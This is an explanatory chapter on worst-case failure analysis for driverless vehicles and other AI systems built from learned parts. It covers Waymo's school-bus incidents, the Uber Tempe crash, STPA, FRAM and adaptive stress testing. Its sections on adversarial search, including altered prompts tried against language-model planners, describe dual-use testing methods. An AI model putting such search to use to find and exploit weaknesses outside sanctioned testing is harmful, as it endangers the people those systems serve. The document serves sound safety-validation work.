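# Worst-case failure analysis for AI systems built from different kinds of components, and who can pause them

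## What worst-case analysis means for a system built from different kinds of components

Engineers use worst-case failure analysis, a branch of safety engineering, to work out how badly a system can fail, in what circumstances and how often, preferably before anyone depends on the system. They developed the methods for aircraft, reactors and chemical plants, where people designed every part and could mostly explain how each one worked. Many newer systems contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. A driverless car may combine several learned components with ordinary software, brakes and steering, and a remote human operator. The worst failures of such a combined system may come from interactions between parts that each work well enough alone.

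### From fault to loss

Safety engineers separate several words that ordinary speech treats as synonyms. A run of incidents with American school buses shows why.

Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 some cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, began to stop for such buses and then drive on too early. Waymo filed a defect report, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), with the road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In it, Waymo traced the behaviour to an interaction between two pieces of software. An existing feature kept cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A release on 20 August added a new method for predicting what other road users were about to do.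 Under the new predictions, the software sometimes classed the waiting car as an obstacle to the bus, and the existing feature made the car drive on. Waymo counted 12 citations and no collisions.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, provides the standard vocabulary. A fault is the cause, or supposed cause, of an error, and an error is a wrong internal state that may lead the system to deliver incorrect service. The fault here was arguably that the software ranked getting out of the bus's way above standing still for it, a ranking that Waymo's remedy ended. The ranking had done no visible harm before August, which makes it a dormant fault that the new prediction method activated. One could blame the prediction method instead, since the definition leaves room for judgement about causes. The error was the stored conclusion that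 the car was blocking the bus. A failure is the event in which service becomes incorrect, so the failure came when the car pulled away. The form it took, leaving a stopped bus too early, is a failure mode.

None of these terms covers harm, so we also need "loss" and "hazard", as defined in the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to one method of hazard analysis. A loss is an outcome that the people affected regard as unacceptable, such as a death. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions. The two are separate because designers can control the hazard but not the Surroundings. For example, Waymo can control whether its car moves past a bus, which is the hazard, but not whether a child steps out. This hazard came close to a loss at least once. In a letter quoted by Michigan Public (2025), a school district's lawyer described a car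 passing a bus while a student was still in the road. A loss did occur in a separate case in Santa Monica, where a Waymo car braked but still struck a student pedestrian, who reported minor injuries to investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

A hazard can also outlast the fault that first produced it. Waymo finished installing its fix on 17 November 2025. On 12 January 2026, one of its cars in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus and sent a remote agent in Michigan a prompt asking whether the bus had active signals. The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The hazard was the same, but this time the wrong answer came from a person. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over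 School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the regulator opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026. Most of the reported incidents occurred after the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

Industries set different thresholds for calling a failure catastrophic. For large aircraft, the US regulation 14 C.F.R. § 25.4 defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the airplane. Under the US military's system safety standard, as described in slides from the NDIA, a defence-industry association, one death is enough. The lower threshold suits road vehicles better, because the public would consider it catastrophic if a driverless car killed one pedestrian.

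### Five kinds of part

An image network, which turns pixels into labels, can miss an object or mislabel it, sometimes with high confidence, when a scene differs from its training pictures. A language model can write fluent, coherent text that is false. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) uses the phrase "coherent hallucinations" for the output of a model that reasons well but has no grounding. A controller that learned to steer or brake by practice, often in simulation, can do well in every situation its training covered and badly in a new one. Rule-based software follows its rules even when they are wrong for the situation. People get tired, misread small pictures on a screen, or give the same answer to so many questions that they repeat it when it no longer fits.

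This variety makes it harder to use the older method of safety analysis, in which an analyst gives each part a probability of failure and combines the figures. Leveson and Thomas point out that this method assumes failures are random events, which is reasonable for a corroding tank but much less so for software or people. Engineers normally gain confidence in a part by understanding how it works in every circumstance, but *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) observes that this is seldom feasible for learned components. The alternative is black-box testing, in which testers supply inputs and check outputs, and Bloomfield and Rushby judge that this gives very low confidence.

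### Why passing every component test is not enough

The Mars Polar Lander's software was written to shut off the descent engines as soon as sensitive sensors in the legs detected touchdown. The sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody had put it in the software requirements, so the software registered the signals as a landing and cut the engines about 40 metres above the surface. Leveson and Thomas ask which component failed, and there is no good answer. They also describe an aircraft that ran off the end of a wet runway. Its wheels were skimming over the water, so the signals that indicate a landing never came, and the software blocked the thrust reversers, as it was designed to do.

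According to the same handbook, testing parts separately and adding up the results is sound only if the parts operate independently, behave in the whole system as they do alone, form no feedback loops, and interact simply enough to be studied in pairs. A driverless vehicle meets none of these conditions. Fog degrades its camera and its laser sensor at once, and every turn of the wheel changes what the camera records next. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) writes that most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old and that their assumptions about the causes of accidents are no longer complete.

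Two recent papers turn the point into mathematics. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, represents a system as a set of capabilities plus rules of the form "these capabilities together yield that one". The closure of a set, written cl, is everything reachable from it by applying the rules until nothing new appears. Let u₁ be the ability to read private files, u₂ the ability to send email outside the company, and f the forbidden result, a leak. There is one rule: u₁ and u₂ together yield f. Then

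cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, but cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}.

A pair of agents can cause the leak even though an agent with either ability alone never can. Spera concedes that the counterexample is deliberately minimal and that security engineers have known about the phenomenon for decades. How often the structure occurs in practice matters more. Of 900 recorded runs from public benchmarks of AI tool use, 42.6% contained at least one step that needed several capabilities at once. That figure counts runs in which such a failure could arise, whether or not one did.

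*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) rules out a certificate for single agents that would show whether any pair of them is safe. The argument also applies to vehicle parts. Suppose detector A is safe with planner 2, and detector B is safe with planner 1, but detector A is unsafe with planner 1. If a pair is safe exactly when both members hold the certificate, then detector A and planner 2 must both hold it, and so must detector B and planner 1. Detector A and planner 1 therefore both hold certificates, even though they are unsafe together. Waymo's case is similar, in that the feature for priority vehicles did not produce this behaviour until it was combined with a different prediction method.

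Proofs of this kind show that safe parts can make an unsafe whole, but not that most accidents happen this way. Aviation's record is better evidence for that. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to build what the specification required. Investigators have attributed them all to earlier steps, above all to safety requirements that did not cover the real hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the requirements did not deal with the failure of a single sensor. This is also why the US aviation regulator certifies airplanes, engines and propellers but never software by itself.

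AI developers mostly report evidence such as benchmark scores, robustness to altered inputs and measures of alignment. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that these are all properties of a component, and that such properties are necessary but not enough to establish safety. They add that treating one large model as the whole system does not avoid the problem, because the model still contains many interacting parts. Component tests are still worth doing, because a vehicle with a bad camera network is dangerous however well its engineers have designed the connections between components.

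### An illustrative shuttle fleet

An invented example makes the questions concrete. All its figures are illustrative. A city plans a fleet of driverless shuttles, each with these parts:

- a camera network, which labels vehicles, people and signals in images;
- a lidar detector, which finds obstacles from the reflections of a scanning laser;
- a vision-language planner, a model that takes in images and text and chooses what the shuttle should do next;
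- a conventional brake controller, ordinary code that turns a request to stop into brake pressure;
- a remote operator, who answers when the shuttle has stopped and the planner cannot resolve the scene.

Suppose the camera network labels a stopped school bus as a parked truck, an error within its permitted rate. The lidar detector correctly reports a large stationary object, and the planner produces a sensible plan for passing a parked truck. The operator receives a still image taken while the bus's flashing lights were dark, and approves the plan. The brake controller receives no request to stop, so it does nothing. The shuttle drives past a bus that is letting children off, even though only one of the five components made a mistake.

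The fleet has 1,000 shuttles that each run 2,000 hours a year, for a total of 2 million hours a year. The city's target is at most one catastrophic event (one that kills at least one person) in 10 million hours. At that rate, the fleet would average one such event about every five years. A single shuttle would need 5,000 years to run 10 million hours, so clean records from a few prototypes provide almost no evidence that the fleet meets the target. If events occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in the first year is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%. The target is also modest compared with aviation, where Bloomfield and Rushby cite a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. The shuttle fleet would take 500 years to run a billion hours.

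### Three meanings of "worst case"

People use "worst-case analysis" to mean at least three different things. *If the AI-enabled system did not work as intended*, a training card for UK Ministry of Defence teams, lists deliberate attacks, lost internet connections, misread human intentions and runaway AI together as types of worst-case scenario. The list is adequate for starting a discussion, which is the card's purpose, but no single method could deal with everything on it.

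Identifying **the worst input an adversary could find** requires a search. The adversary, either a real attacker or a program simulating one, looks for a sequence of disturbances X = (x₁, …, x_N), such as glare, a sensor dropout and a badly timed pedestrian, that ends in failure. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) calls the search for any such sequence falsification. Given a model p(X) of how likely each sequence is, engineers can also look for the most likely failure, the failing X with the highest p(X), as Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* explains. Finding one failure proves that the shuttle can fail, but finding none proves very little, since a better search might have succeeded.

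**The worst event to expect in a given amount of use** is a question for statistics. The quantity of interest is the total probability of all the failing sequences, which for a finite list is

P(failure) = the sum of p(X) over every X that ends in failure.

The shuttle target and the aviation categories are of this kind. A "remote" failure condition is one that a given airplane is not expected to experience in its lifetime but that may occur several times across all airplanes of its type. The answer is only as accurate as p(X), and a model of ordinary traffic assigns almost no probability to the attacker with the paint.

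To analyze **the worst outcome physically possible**, an engineer tries to prove that the harm stays below some limit in every case the assumptions allow. This limit, called a bound, holds only as long as the assumptions do. Nuclear engineers handle this by choosing design basis events, which are justified extremes that the plant must withstand, such as the largest credible tsunami. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the idea for AI, though they doubt that anyone can list a set of extremes that covers enough cases.

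Search shows that the true worst case is at least as bad as the worst failure found so far, and a proof shows that it is no worse than the proven bound. Statistics measure how often failures happen, and arguments go wrong when one person is talking about frequency and the other about severity. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* includes Waymo's response to the incidents, which cited thousands of safe encounters a week, no collisions and a better record than human drivers. The comparison with humans deserves some weight, since five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January. But Waymo's response is about rates, while a parent who has watched a car pass a bus with a child in the road is asking how bad a failure could be.

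Bloomfield and Rushby urge developers to study representative risks as well as extreme ones, because a minor risk can become intolerable when a system repeats it on a vast scale, as a large fleet does.

### The order of the work and the decision at the end

Engineers start by mapping the system and listing its hazards, because they have to decide what counts as a failure before they can search for one. After the search, they estimate the rate of failures too rare to observe, or prove a bound where they can. They also measure whether the components fail together, because a lidar detector that misses the same objects as the camera network is a poor backup. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook on autonomous systems by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, follows a similar order, from falsification through failure probability to formal methods and monitoring during operation. Some failures will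 still occur during operation, so engineers monitor the system and give it a fallback, a simpler behaviour to switch to when its main behaviour is no longer trustworthy. The order is not strict, because engineers have to return to the hazard list after each remedy. A fire suppression system, for example, removes one hazard but adds its own.

The analysis informs a decision about fielding the system, which means putting it into operational use. That decision usually rests on a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Bloomfield and Rushby want to use it to judge how safe the system is and how confident anyone can be in that assessment. The city can then proceed with the shuttles, stop, or restrict them to narrower operating conditions (the places, inputs and circumstances for which they are approved). For example, it might keep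 them off the roads while school buses are running. The Austin school district asked Waymo for this restriction in November 2025, and a district spokesperson told CBS News that the company had refused. The district had no pause authority, the recognised power to halt a system until stated conditions are met.

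## Mapping the system and listing its hazards

Before engineers look for failures in the shuttle fleet, they have to decide what counts as part of the system. Leveson and Thomas recommend including whatever designers can at least partly control. By that rule, the shuttles, the remote operators and the operators' written instructions are inside the boundary, while school buses, children and fog are outside. Some items are harder to place, such as the mobile network that carries pictures to the operators. Another company runs the network, so it is outside, but the city decided to depend on it, and that decision is inside.

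The people with a stake in the system then name the losses they will not accept. Parents and passengers will start with death and injury. The city may add damaged vehicles, stranded passengers and leaked street footage. A loss should not mention a component or a cause, because listing "brake failure" will lead the team to think about brakes before anything else.

### Who controls what

Software teams often draw a system as a diagram of where data flows. For hazard analysis a control structure is more useful, because it shows who can give commands to whom and what information comes back. Controllers can be people or programs. Each has some way of choosing its commands, which may be a rulebook or a trained network, and a process model, meaning its current picture of whatever it controls. A simplified version for the shuttles looks like this:

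| Controller | Commands it gives | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| City transport office | Approved routes and hours | Monthly incident reports |
| Remote operator | Approve or reject a plan | One still image and a question |
| Vision-language planner | Brake, steer, proceed | Camera labels, lidar obstacles |
| Brake controller | Brake pressure | Wheel speed |

The table shows two gaps. The planner gets no feedback on whether the brake controller acted on its request, and the operator never sees what the shuttle did after the answer. Holthaus says in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that gaps like these are common at Google, where developers usually design the command path carefully but spend much less time on the feedback. In one Google diagram with only four boxes, the team immediately saw that one controller lacked the information needed for its decisions.

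A command shown in the diagram may not be followed. The shuttle company can tell operators to ask for a second image when they are unsure, but the analysis must also cover what happens when they are busy and don't. *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) points out that learned components also tend to appear in the diagram twice. The planner controls the brakes, but the operator and the company that trained the planner also try to control it.

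With the map in hand, the team lists hazards. (Leveson and Thomas put the hazards before the map. The order matters little, since each usually leads to corrections in the other.) Three for the shuttles might be:

- H1: a shuttle moves past a school bus that is loading or unloading children;
- H2: a shuttle comes too close to a person, vehicle or obstacle;
- H3: a shuttle stands where other traffic is likely to hit it.

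The list includes H3 because stopping is not always safe. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards and avoiding the word "unsafe", since "the shuttle drives unsafely" doesn't specify what to prevent. Inverting a hazard gives a constraint, such as that a shuttle must not move past a school bus that is loading or unloading children. A second kind of constraint covers failures of the first. If a shuttle does start to pass the bus, the system must detect this and stop the shuttle before it reaches the door. Neither constraint specifies a sensor or a program, so the designers are free to find a better solution than the first one they think of.

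### FMEA, fault trees and HAZOP

Engineers had three well-established ways of working from here long before learned components arrived. All the figures in the shuttle examples below are illustrative.

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the ways each component can fail and traces what each failure does to the system. In many versions, the analyst then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the scores. One line for the shuttle would be: *camera network; labels a stopped school bus as a parked truck; planner drives past the bus; severity 10, frequency 3, detection 6; score 180.* The score is a crude way to set priorities, because a moderate nuisance that happens more often (5 × 6 × 6) also scores 180.

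A fault tree works downwards from one unwanted event. The analyst asks what could bring it about and joins the causes with AND and OR gates. One branch for the shuttle would be: *shuttle passes a stopped school bus IF the camera network mislabels the bus AND the operator approves the plan.* If the camera network mislabels one stopped bus in 1,000 and the operator wrongly approves one plan in 100, the branch has a probability of

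0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000 encounters. The multiplication is valid only if the two errors are independent. They probably aren't, because the operator is looking at a picture from the same camera in the same bad light.

The hazard and operability study (HAZOP) originated in the chemical industry. A team goes through the design one flow at a time and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "late" to what the designers intended. A line for the shuttle would be: *brake request from planner to brake controller; LATE; a crowded scene slows the planner; shuttle stops beyond the bus's stop arm; reduce speed near schools.* Because the team looks for deviations, it can catch problems in which nothing has broken.

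Suppose the camera network's label for a distant vehicle flickers between "bus" and "truck" several times a second. The planner requests braking whenever the label is "bus" and withdraws the request whenever it is "truck". To filter out electrical noise, the brake controller ignores any request shorter than a fifth of a second, so the shuttle never brakes. Yet the camera network is within its permitted error rate, the planner responds sensibly to each label, and the filter works as specified.

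An FMEA would list the wrong label and a broken brake controller, but probably not a filter that works. A fault tree can include the flicker only if the analyst has already thought of it. HAZOP has the best chance of finding the problem, since somebody might apply the guide word "less" to the duration of the request. That person would also need to know about the filter, which doesn't count as a deviation because it is part of the design intent. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), a study of electric aircraft that take off vertically, attributes the weakness to a shared assumption that accidents follow a linear chain of events. This criticism seems fair for FMEA and fault trees, but a little too strong for HAZOP.

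Leveson and Thomas describe an example from the Washington state ferries. A car rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When a ferry sailed, the parked rental cars moved with their engines off, so the devices disabled all of them. The ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. An FMEA of the device would have covered what happens when it breaks, but here it was working as designed.

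### STPA and the brake command

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is based on a theory developed by Nancy Leveson of MIT, which treats safety as a problem of control. In this theory, accidents happen when a constraint that the system needs goes unenforced. A broken part is one of several possible reasons for this.

The method has four steps. In the first, the team defines losses, hazards and constraints, and in the second it draws the control structure, both as described above. The third step goes through every command in the structure and asks when it would lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas call each such case an unsafe control action and sort them into four kinds. Here they are for the planner's brake command:

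| Kind of unsafe control action | Example for the shuttle |
|---|---|
| Not given | The planner does not request braking as the shuttle approaches a school bus that is unloading children (H1) |
| Given wrongly | The planner requests hard braking on a clear road with a truck close behind (H3) |
| Wrong time or order | The planner requests braking too late to stop before the bus's stop arm (H1) |
| Wrong duration | The planner releases the brakes while children are still getting off (H1) |

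"Given wrongly" includes braking too weakly or on only one side. "Wrong duration" applies only to commands that continue over time. The same four questions apply to shutdown commands, so a shutdown that comes too late is also an unsafe control action.

Every entry has to state the actual conditions that make the command dangerous, not what the controller has registered. "The planner releases the brakes because it has classified the bus as empty" is a poor entry because it names one cause and leaves out the others. The team also lists an action even when a safeguard exists. Leveson and Thomas insist on this because the safeguard might fail, and because nobody would deliberately design the planner to release the brakes early just because an operator might notice.

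The fourth step asks why each unsafe action might happen. Take the release of the brakes while children are still getting off. The analyst works backwards:

1. The planner releases the brakes because its process model records the bus as parked and inactive.
2. The process model is wrong because the operator answered that the bus had no active signals.
3. The operator gave that answer because, as in the earlier example, the picture caught the bus between two flashes.
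4. There was no second picture to correct the first, because the shuttle sends a single still to save network capacity.

This is a complete causal scenario, and no component in it has failed. It also produces requirements specific enough to implement. The shuttle must send images covering at least one full flash cycle, and the planner must not release the brakes based on a single still image.

The fourth step also covers commands that a controller gives correctly but that a later component loses or distorts. The flickering label is an example, because the planner sent a brake request and the filter discarded it. The brake controller could report every request it ignores, or the planner could hold a brake request for a full second once it detects any sign of a school bus. But holding the brakes longer leaves the shuttle standing in traffic more often, which is hazard H3, so the team has to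 revisit its table.

### Ordinary variation

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which the Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed, examines variation in how work is done instead of searching for unsafe acts. Hollnagel assumes that people and machines never do a job in exactly the same way twice, and that the adjustments that usually make work succeed also occasionally make it go wrong. Harm can come from several small variations that happen to coincide, an effect he calls functional resonance.

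A FRAM analyst describes the system as a set of functions, meaning things that somebody or something has to do. Each function has six aspects. For "answer the shuttle's question" they might be:

- input: the question arrives;
- output: a yes or no;
- precondition: an operator is on duty;
- resource: a picture, and the operator's attention;
- control: the company's instructions;
- time: an answer within 10 seconds.

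The analyst then considers how much each function normally varies in timing and precision, follows the connections between functions to see where variations could add up, and looks for ways to dampen them. Suppose the picture may be up to 3 seconds old when the operator sees it, the operator may take up to 10 seconds to answer, and the planner may take up to 2 seconds to act. The total delay is perhaps 6 seconds on a typical day, but it can reach 15 seconds even when every function stays within its limit. In that time, a bus that was just parked when the shuttle took the picture may have started letting children off.

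FRAM is good at this sort of problem, and especially at describing work as people really do it rather than as it is written in the manual. But nearly everything in it varies, and it has no equivalent of STPA's table of unsafe actions to limit the search. A large model can therefore have so many connections that the analyst has to judge which ones matter.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's 2019 report includes a second-by-second reconstruction of the crash.

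The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then switched between "vehicle" and "other", and later settled for a time on "bicycle". It never classified her as a pedestrian, because the design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it kept predicting her path from scratch and for much of the time treated her as a stationary object.

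The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking because earlier versions had reacted to too many false alarms. When the delay ended, the car could no longer stop in time. Uber had designed the system to respond to that situation with an audible warning and a gradual slowdown, not full braking. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

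Volvo had fitted the car with its own emergency braking, but Uber's setup disabled it whenever the automated system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with that braking on, and the car avoided hitting Herzberg in 17 of them. The remaining protection was the operator in the driver's seat, who had been watching a television show on her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact and braked after it. Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one some months earlier.

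The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Putting the operator first is understandable, since an attentive driver would probably have stopped. But each of Uber's decisions depended on the others. The one-second delay made sense if the operator would act during it, but the car gave no warning until it was over. Disabling Volvo's automatic braking prevented two systems from trying to control the brakes at once, but it also removed the only automatic protection that did not depend on Uber's software. The changing labels, cautious delay and bored operator are all examples of the ordinary variation that FRAM analysts look for.

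Filling in STPA's table would have led analysts to consider braking that comes too late, and the fourth step would have led them to the missing warning. Older methods could also have caught some of the problems. An FMEA, for example, could easily have included a line for unstable labels. Uber had no formal safety plan at the time, so the Tempe crash is better evidence for doing some systematic analysis than for choosing one method over another.

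### Does STPA find more?

In their STPA handbook, Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison they know of, STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and many more, at lower cost. This is a strong claim, and they are not independent judges of the method. A longer list is also not necessarily better, since the extra causes might be trivial.

The best evidence for System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) comes from a trial sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). About 20 specialists from the FAA, NASA and other aviation bodies learned STPA and applied it to systems that had already passed the standard safety process, including software that shuts down an engine stuck at high thrust on the ground. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) reports that the specialists found real flaws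 that independent teams had overlooked.

vanHoudt and Thomas (2025), in *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation*, describe three design flaws, each of which could shut down both engines. One needed two failures and another needed a single failure. The last needed none: three systems interacted so that, in certain conditions, moving the thrust levers faster than usual would stop both engines. Aircraft with these systems were already flying.

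The specialists compared their results with what had happened in service only after they had finished the analysis. The protection software had stopped both engines on one aircraft in 2016 and on another in 2018. The second aircraft was stuck on the runway while maintenance staff looked for a broken part, though no part had broken. The flaws behind both events matched the STPA findings. This match is much more persuasive than the survey that accompanied the trial, because enthusiasm for STPA cannot explain why two aircraft lost both engines in the way the analysis described. In the survey, 69% of participants thought STPA would catch the 737 MAX's problems more reliably than current practice, but they had just taken a course in STPA, and Thomas, who led the evaluation, co-wrote the handbook.

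Thomas and Van Houdt also describe a 2014 exercise at Rolls-Royce that applied STPA to an engine control system after standard reviews and two years of flight testing. STPA found 30 more causes of unsafe behaviour and forced several late design changes.

For software, the most cited case is a pilot at Google. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) relays the company's 2021 account that two engineers, working part-time for five months, identified defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. If this is right, the effort was small relative to the benefit. But Google made the estimate itself, with hindsight, when it is easier to recognise which defects mattered.

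Google kept using the method. *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, published by the computing association USENIX, reports that an analysis takes a matter of engineer-weeks and that Google's engineers have found hundreds of scenarios before they caused an outage. It illustrates the approach with an outage from 2021. An automatic program reduced the computing quota of any service that consistently used less than its share. Faulty data made one critical service appear to need far less than it did, so the program scheduled a cut. It waited several weeks so that a person could object, but no one was told that the cut was coming. The cut then went ahead and caused a significant outage.

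Like Uber's one-second delay, the precaution was useless because the designers allowed time for a human to intervene but included no message prompting the human to act.

### Objections

**Results depend on who does the analysis.** Two teams will choose different boundaries, levels of detail and contexts. Thomas and Van Houdt advise every team to include an experienced facilitator and warn that success is limited without one. Learning that role usually takes years of practice. Holthaus found that a two-day workshop was too short to teach Google engineers to draw a control structure at a useful level of detail. Most people who attended a later three-day course never tried STPA on their own systems.

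Even talented, experienced engineers can get STPA wrong. *Quality Control for RealWorld STPA* (2026) describes an audit of a government-funded project where such engineers had spent years applying STPA to a high-consequence information system without producing the expected results. The auditors checked the work against a 2025 industry standard for STPA so that the sponsors could decide whether to proceed, change course or pause.

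Thomas and Van Houdt report some contrary evidence: later researchers gave the Rolls-Royce system to practitioners with standard STPA training, who consistently found the same critical flaws. FMEA scores and the results of HAZOP meetings also depend on who takes part. Still, a city commissioning an analysis of its shuttles should probably pay for two teams and examine anything that only one of them found.

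**Nobody can show that the list is complete.** Leveson and Thomas describe the four kinds of unsafe control action as provably complete, and for a given command this is plausible. A controller either gives the command or doesn't, and if it does, the content, timing or duration may be wrong. But the proof covers only the columns of the table, not whether the team has included every controller, command and circumstance. An engineer working on a rental car's anti-theft device, for example, had no obvious reason to think of ferries. Mylius argues that a systematic method at least makes coverage easier to check, because each scenario traces back to a command, a hazard and a loss. This is an advantage over brainstorming, but a reviewer can only trace what is on the diagram.

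Learned components make this worse, because a person may not think to write down the circumstances in which an image network makes mistakes. Barrett and colleagues give analysts a set of prompts about AI to use in the fourth step. But they limit their framework to a simple control loop, which leaves out both systems with several AI agents and controllers that are part human and part AI. The shuttle's planner and remote operator together come close to being such a controller.

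**STPA and FRAM give no probability.** Their lists of scenarios therefore can't show whether the fleet meets the city's target for catastrophic events. Analysts can't rank the scenarios by likelihood either, because STPA deliberately assumes the worst surroundings. They can rank them by severity of loss, but that doesn't help much because nearly all of the scenarios end the same way, with a child in the road.

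Mylius replies that where data are scarce and the stakes are severe, expert judgement may be more suitable than calculation. A precise number can mislead. Leveson and Thomas recall an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. But the city still has to decide which problems to fix first, because it can't afford to fix them all. A fault tree remains the better tool for a brake valve with decades of failure records.

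Testers can also use the scenarios as instructions. For the flickering label, an automated search can vary the flicker rate, the filter length and the shuttle's speed, and look for combinations in which the shuttle fails to stop.

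## Searching for failures before fielding

Once the shuttle team has a list of hazards, it can look for ways each one could happen. Engineers search mostly in simulation, where the shuttle can crash thousands of times without hurting anyone, because waiting for prototypes to fail on real streets would be slow and dangerous.

### Any failure and the most likely failure

The simulator plays a sequence of disturbances X, such as rain, glare and a pedestrian's movements, against the system. A safety margin c(X) records how close the run came to breaking a requirement. Falsification is then the task

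find any X for which c(X) < 0.

With the likelihood model p(X), the search for the most likely failure becomes

among all X for which c(X) < 0, find the one with the highest p(X).

A margin is more useful than a plain pass or fail because, as Corso and colleagues explain, it steers the search towards less safe runs. Likelihood matters because in many settings some failure is almost always reachable, as Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing*. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into your lane at the last moment, and no software could avoid it.

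In an illustrative example, a shuttle approaches a crosswalk at 10 metres per second, and a pedestrian steps out when the shuttle is 20 metres away. The shuttle covers 5 metres while it reacts and 10 metres while it brakes, so it stops 5 metres short of the pedestrian. Rain lengthens the braking distance to 12.5 metres. Glare delays the camera network by 0.4 seconds, during which the shuttle travels another 4 metres. A hasty pedestrian steps out when the shuttle is 14 metres away. The chance of rain is 10%, and the chance of a hasty pedestrian is 0.1%. The chance of glare is 2% on a dry road and 5% on a wet one, because wet roads reflect low sun.

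| Rain | Glare | Pedestrian | Margin | Chance per approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Ordinary | 5 m | 88% |
| Yes | No | Ordinary | 2.5 m | 9.5% |
| No | Yes | Ordinary | 1 m | 1.8% |
| Yes | Yes | Ordinary | −1.5 m | 0.5% |
| No | No | Hasty | −1 m | 0.09% |
| Yes | Yes | Hasty | −7.5 m | 0.0005% |

The shuttle can handle rain or glare alone, but not both together. Falsification could return any of the last three rows. A search for the lowest margin would return the last row, a failure that happens about once in 200,000 approaches. The most likely failure is rain with glare, which happens once in 200 approaches, and the team should probably fix that first.

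This scene has only eight combinations (the table leaves out two), so searching them doesn't require an algorithm. But a simulator with a choice of ten disturbances at each of 50 time steps has 10⁵⁰ possible sequences.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing handles such large spaces with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. The program acts as the adversary. Its objective is to maximise

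p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × … × p(x_T | s_T), subject to the run ending in failure,

where x_t is the disturbance at step t and s_t is the state of the simulation at that moment. The search works like this:

1. The simulator sets up the scene.
2. The search program picks a disturbance for the next moment, such as a burst of glare.
3. The shuttle's software reacts, and the simulator moves forward one step.
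4. The program receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability as its reward. This is close to zero for common disturbances and strongly negative for rare ones.
5. When the run ends, the program pays no penalty if the shuttle failed. Otherwise it pays a large one, which grows with the remaining margin.
6. The program starts again, favouring choices that earned high totals but still trying others.

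Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the most likely failure has the highest total. Suppose the penalty for not causing a failure is 100 points plus 10 per metre of margin. The uneventful run then scores about −150, rain alone −127 and glare alone −114, and these rising scores guide the program toward a failure. Among the runs that fail, rain with glare scores −5.3, the hasty pedestrian on a dry road −7.0, and all three together −12.2.

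The penalty has to be large. If it were only one point per metre, rain alone would score −4.9, higher than any failure, and the program would learn to produce harmless rain instead of failures.

The search works without access to the system's internals. Lee and colleagues' program controlled only the seeds that start the simulator's random-number generator, and replaying those seeds reproduced the same failure. A city could test a supplier's planner this way without seeing its code. Researchers have also used the method to search through altered prompts for language-model planners such as DeepSeek-R1, according to *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026).

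Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, name two weaknesses of the method. It needs accurate models of everyone in the scene, and it can get stuck on a failure that is more likely than similar ones but not the most likely overall. A search that found the hasty pedestrian early might spend the rest of its time refining the pedestrian's path and never test rain with glare.

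### Aircraft and ships

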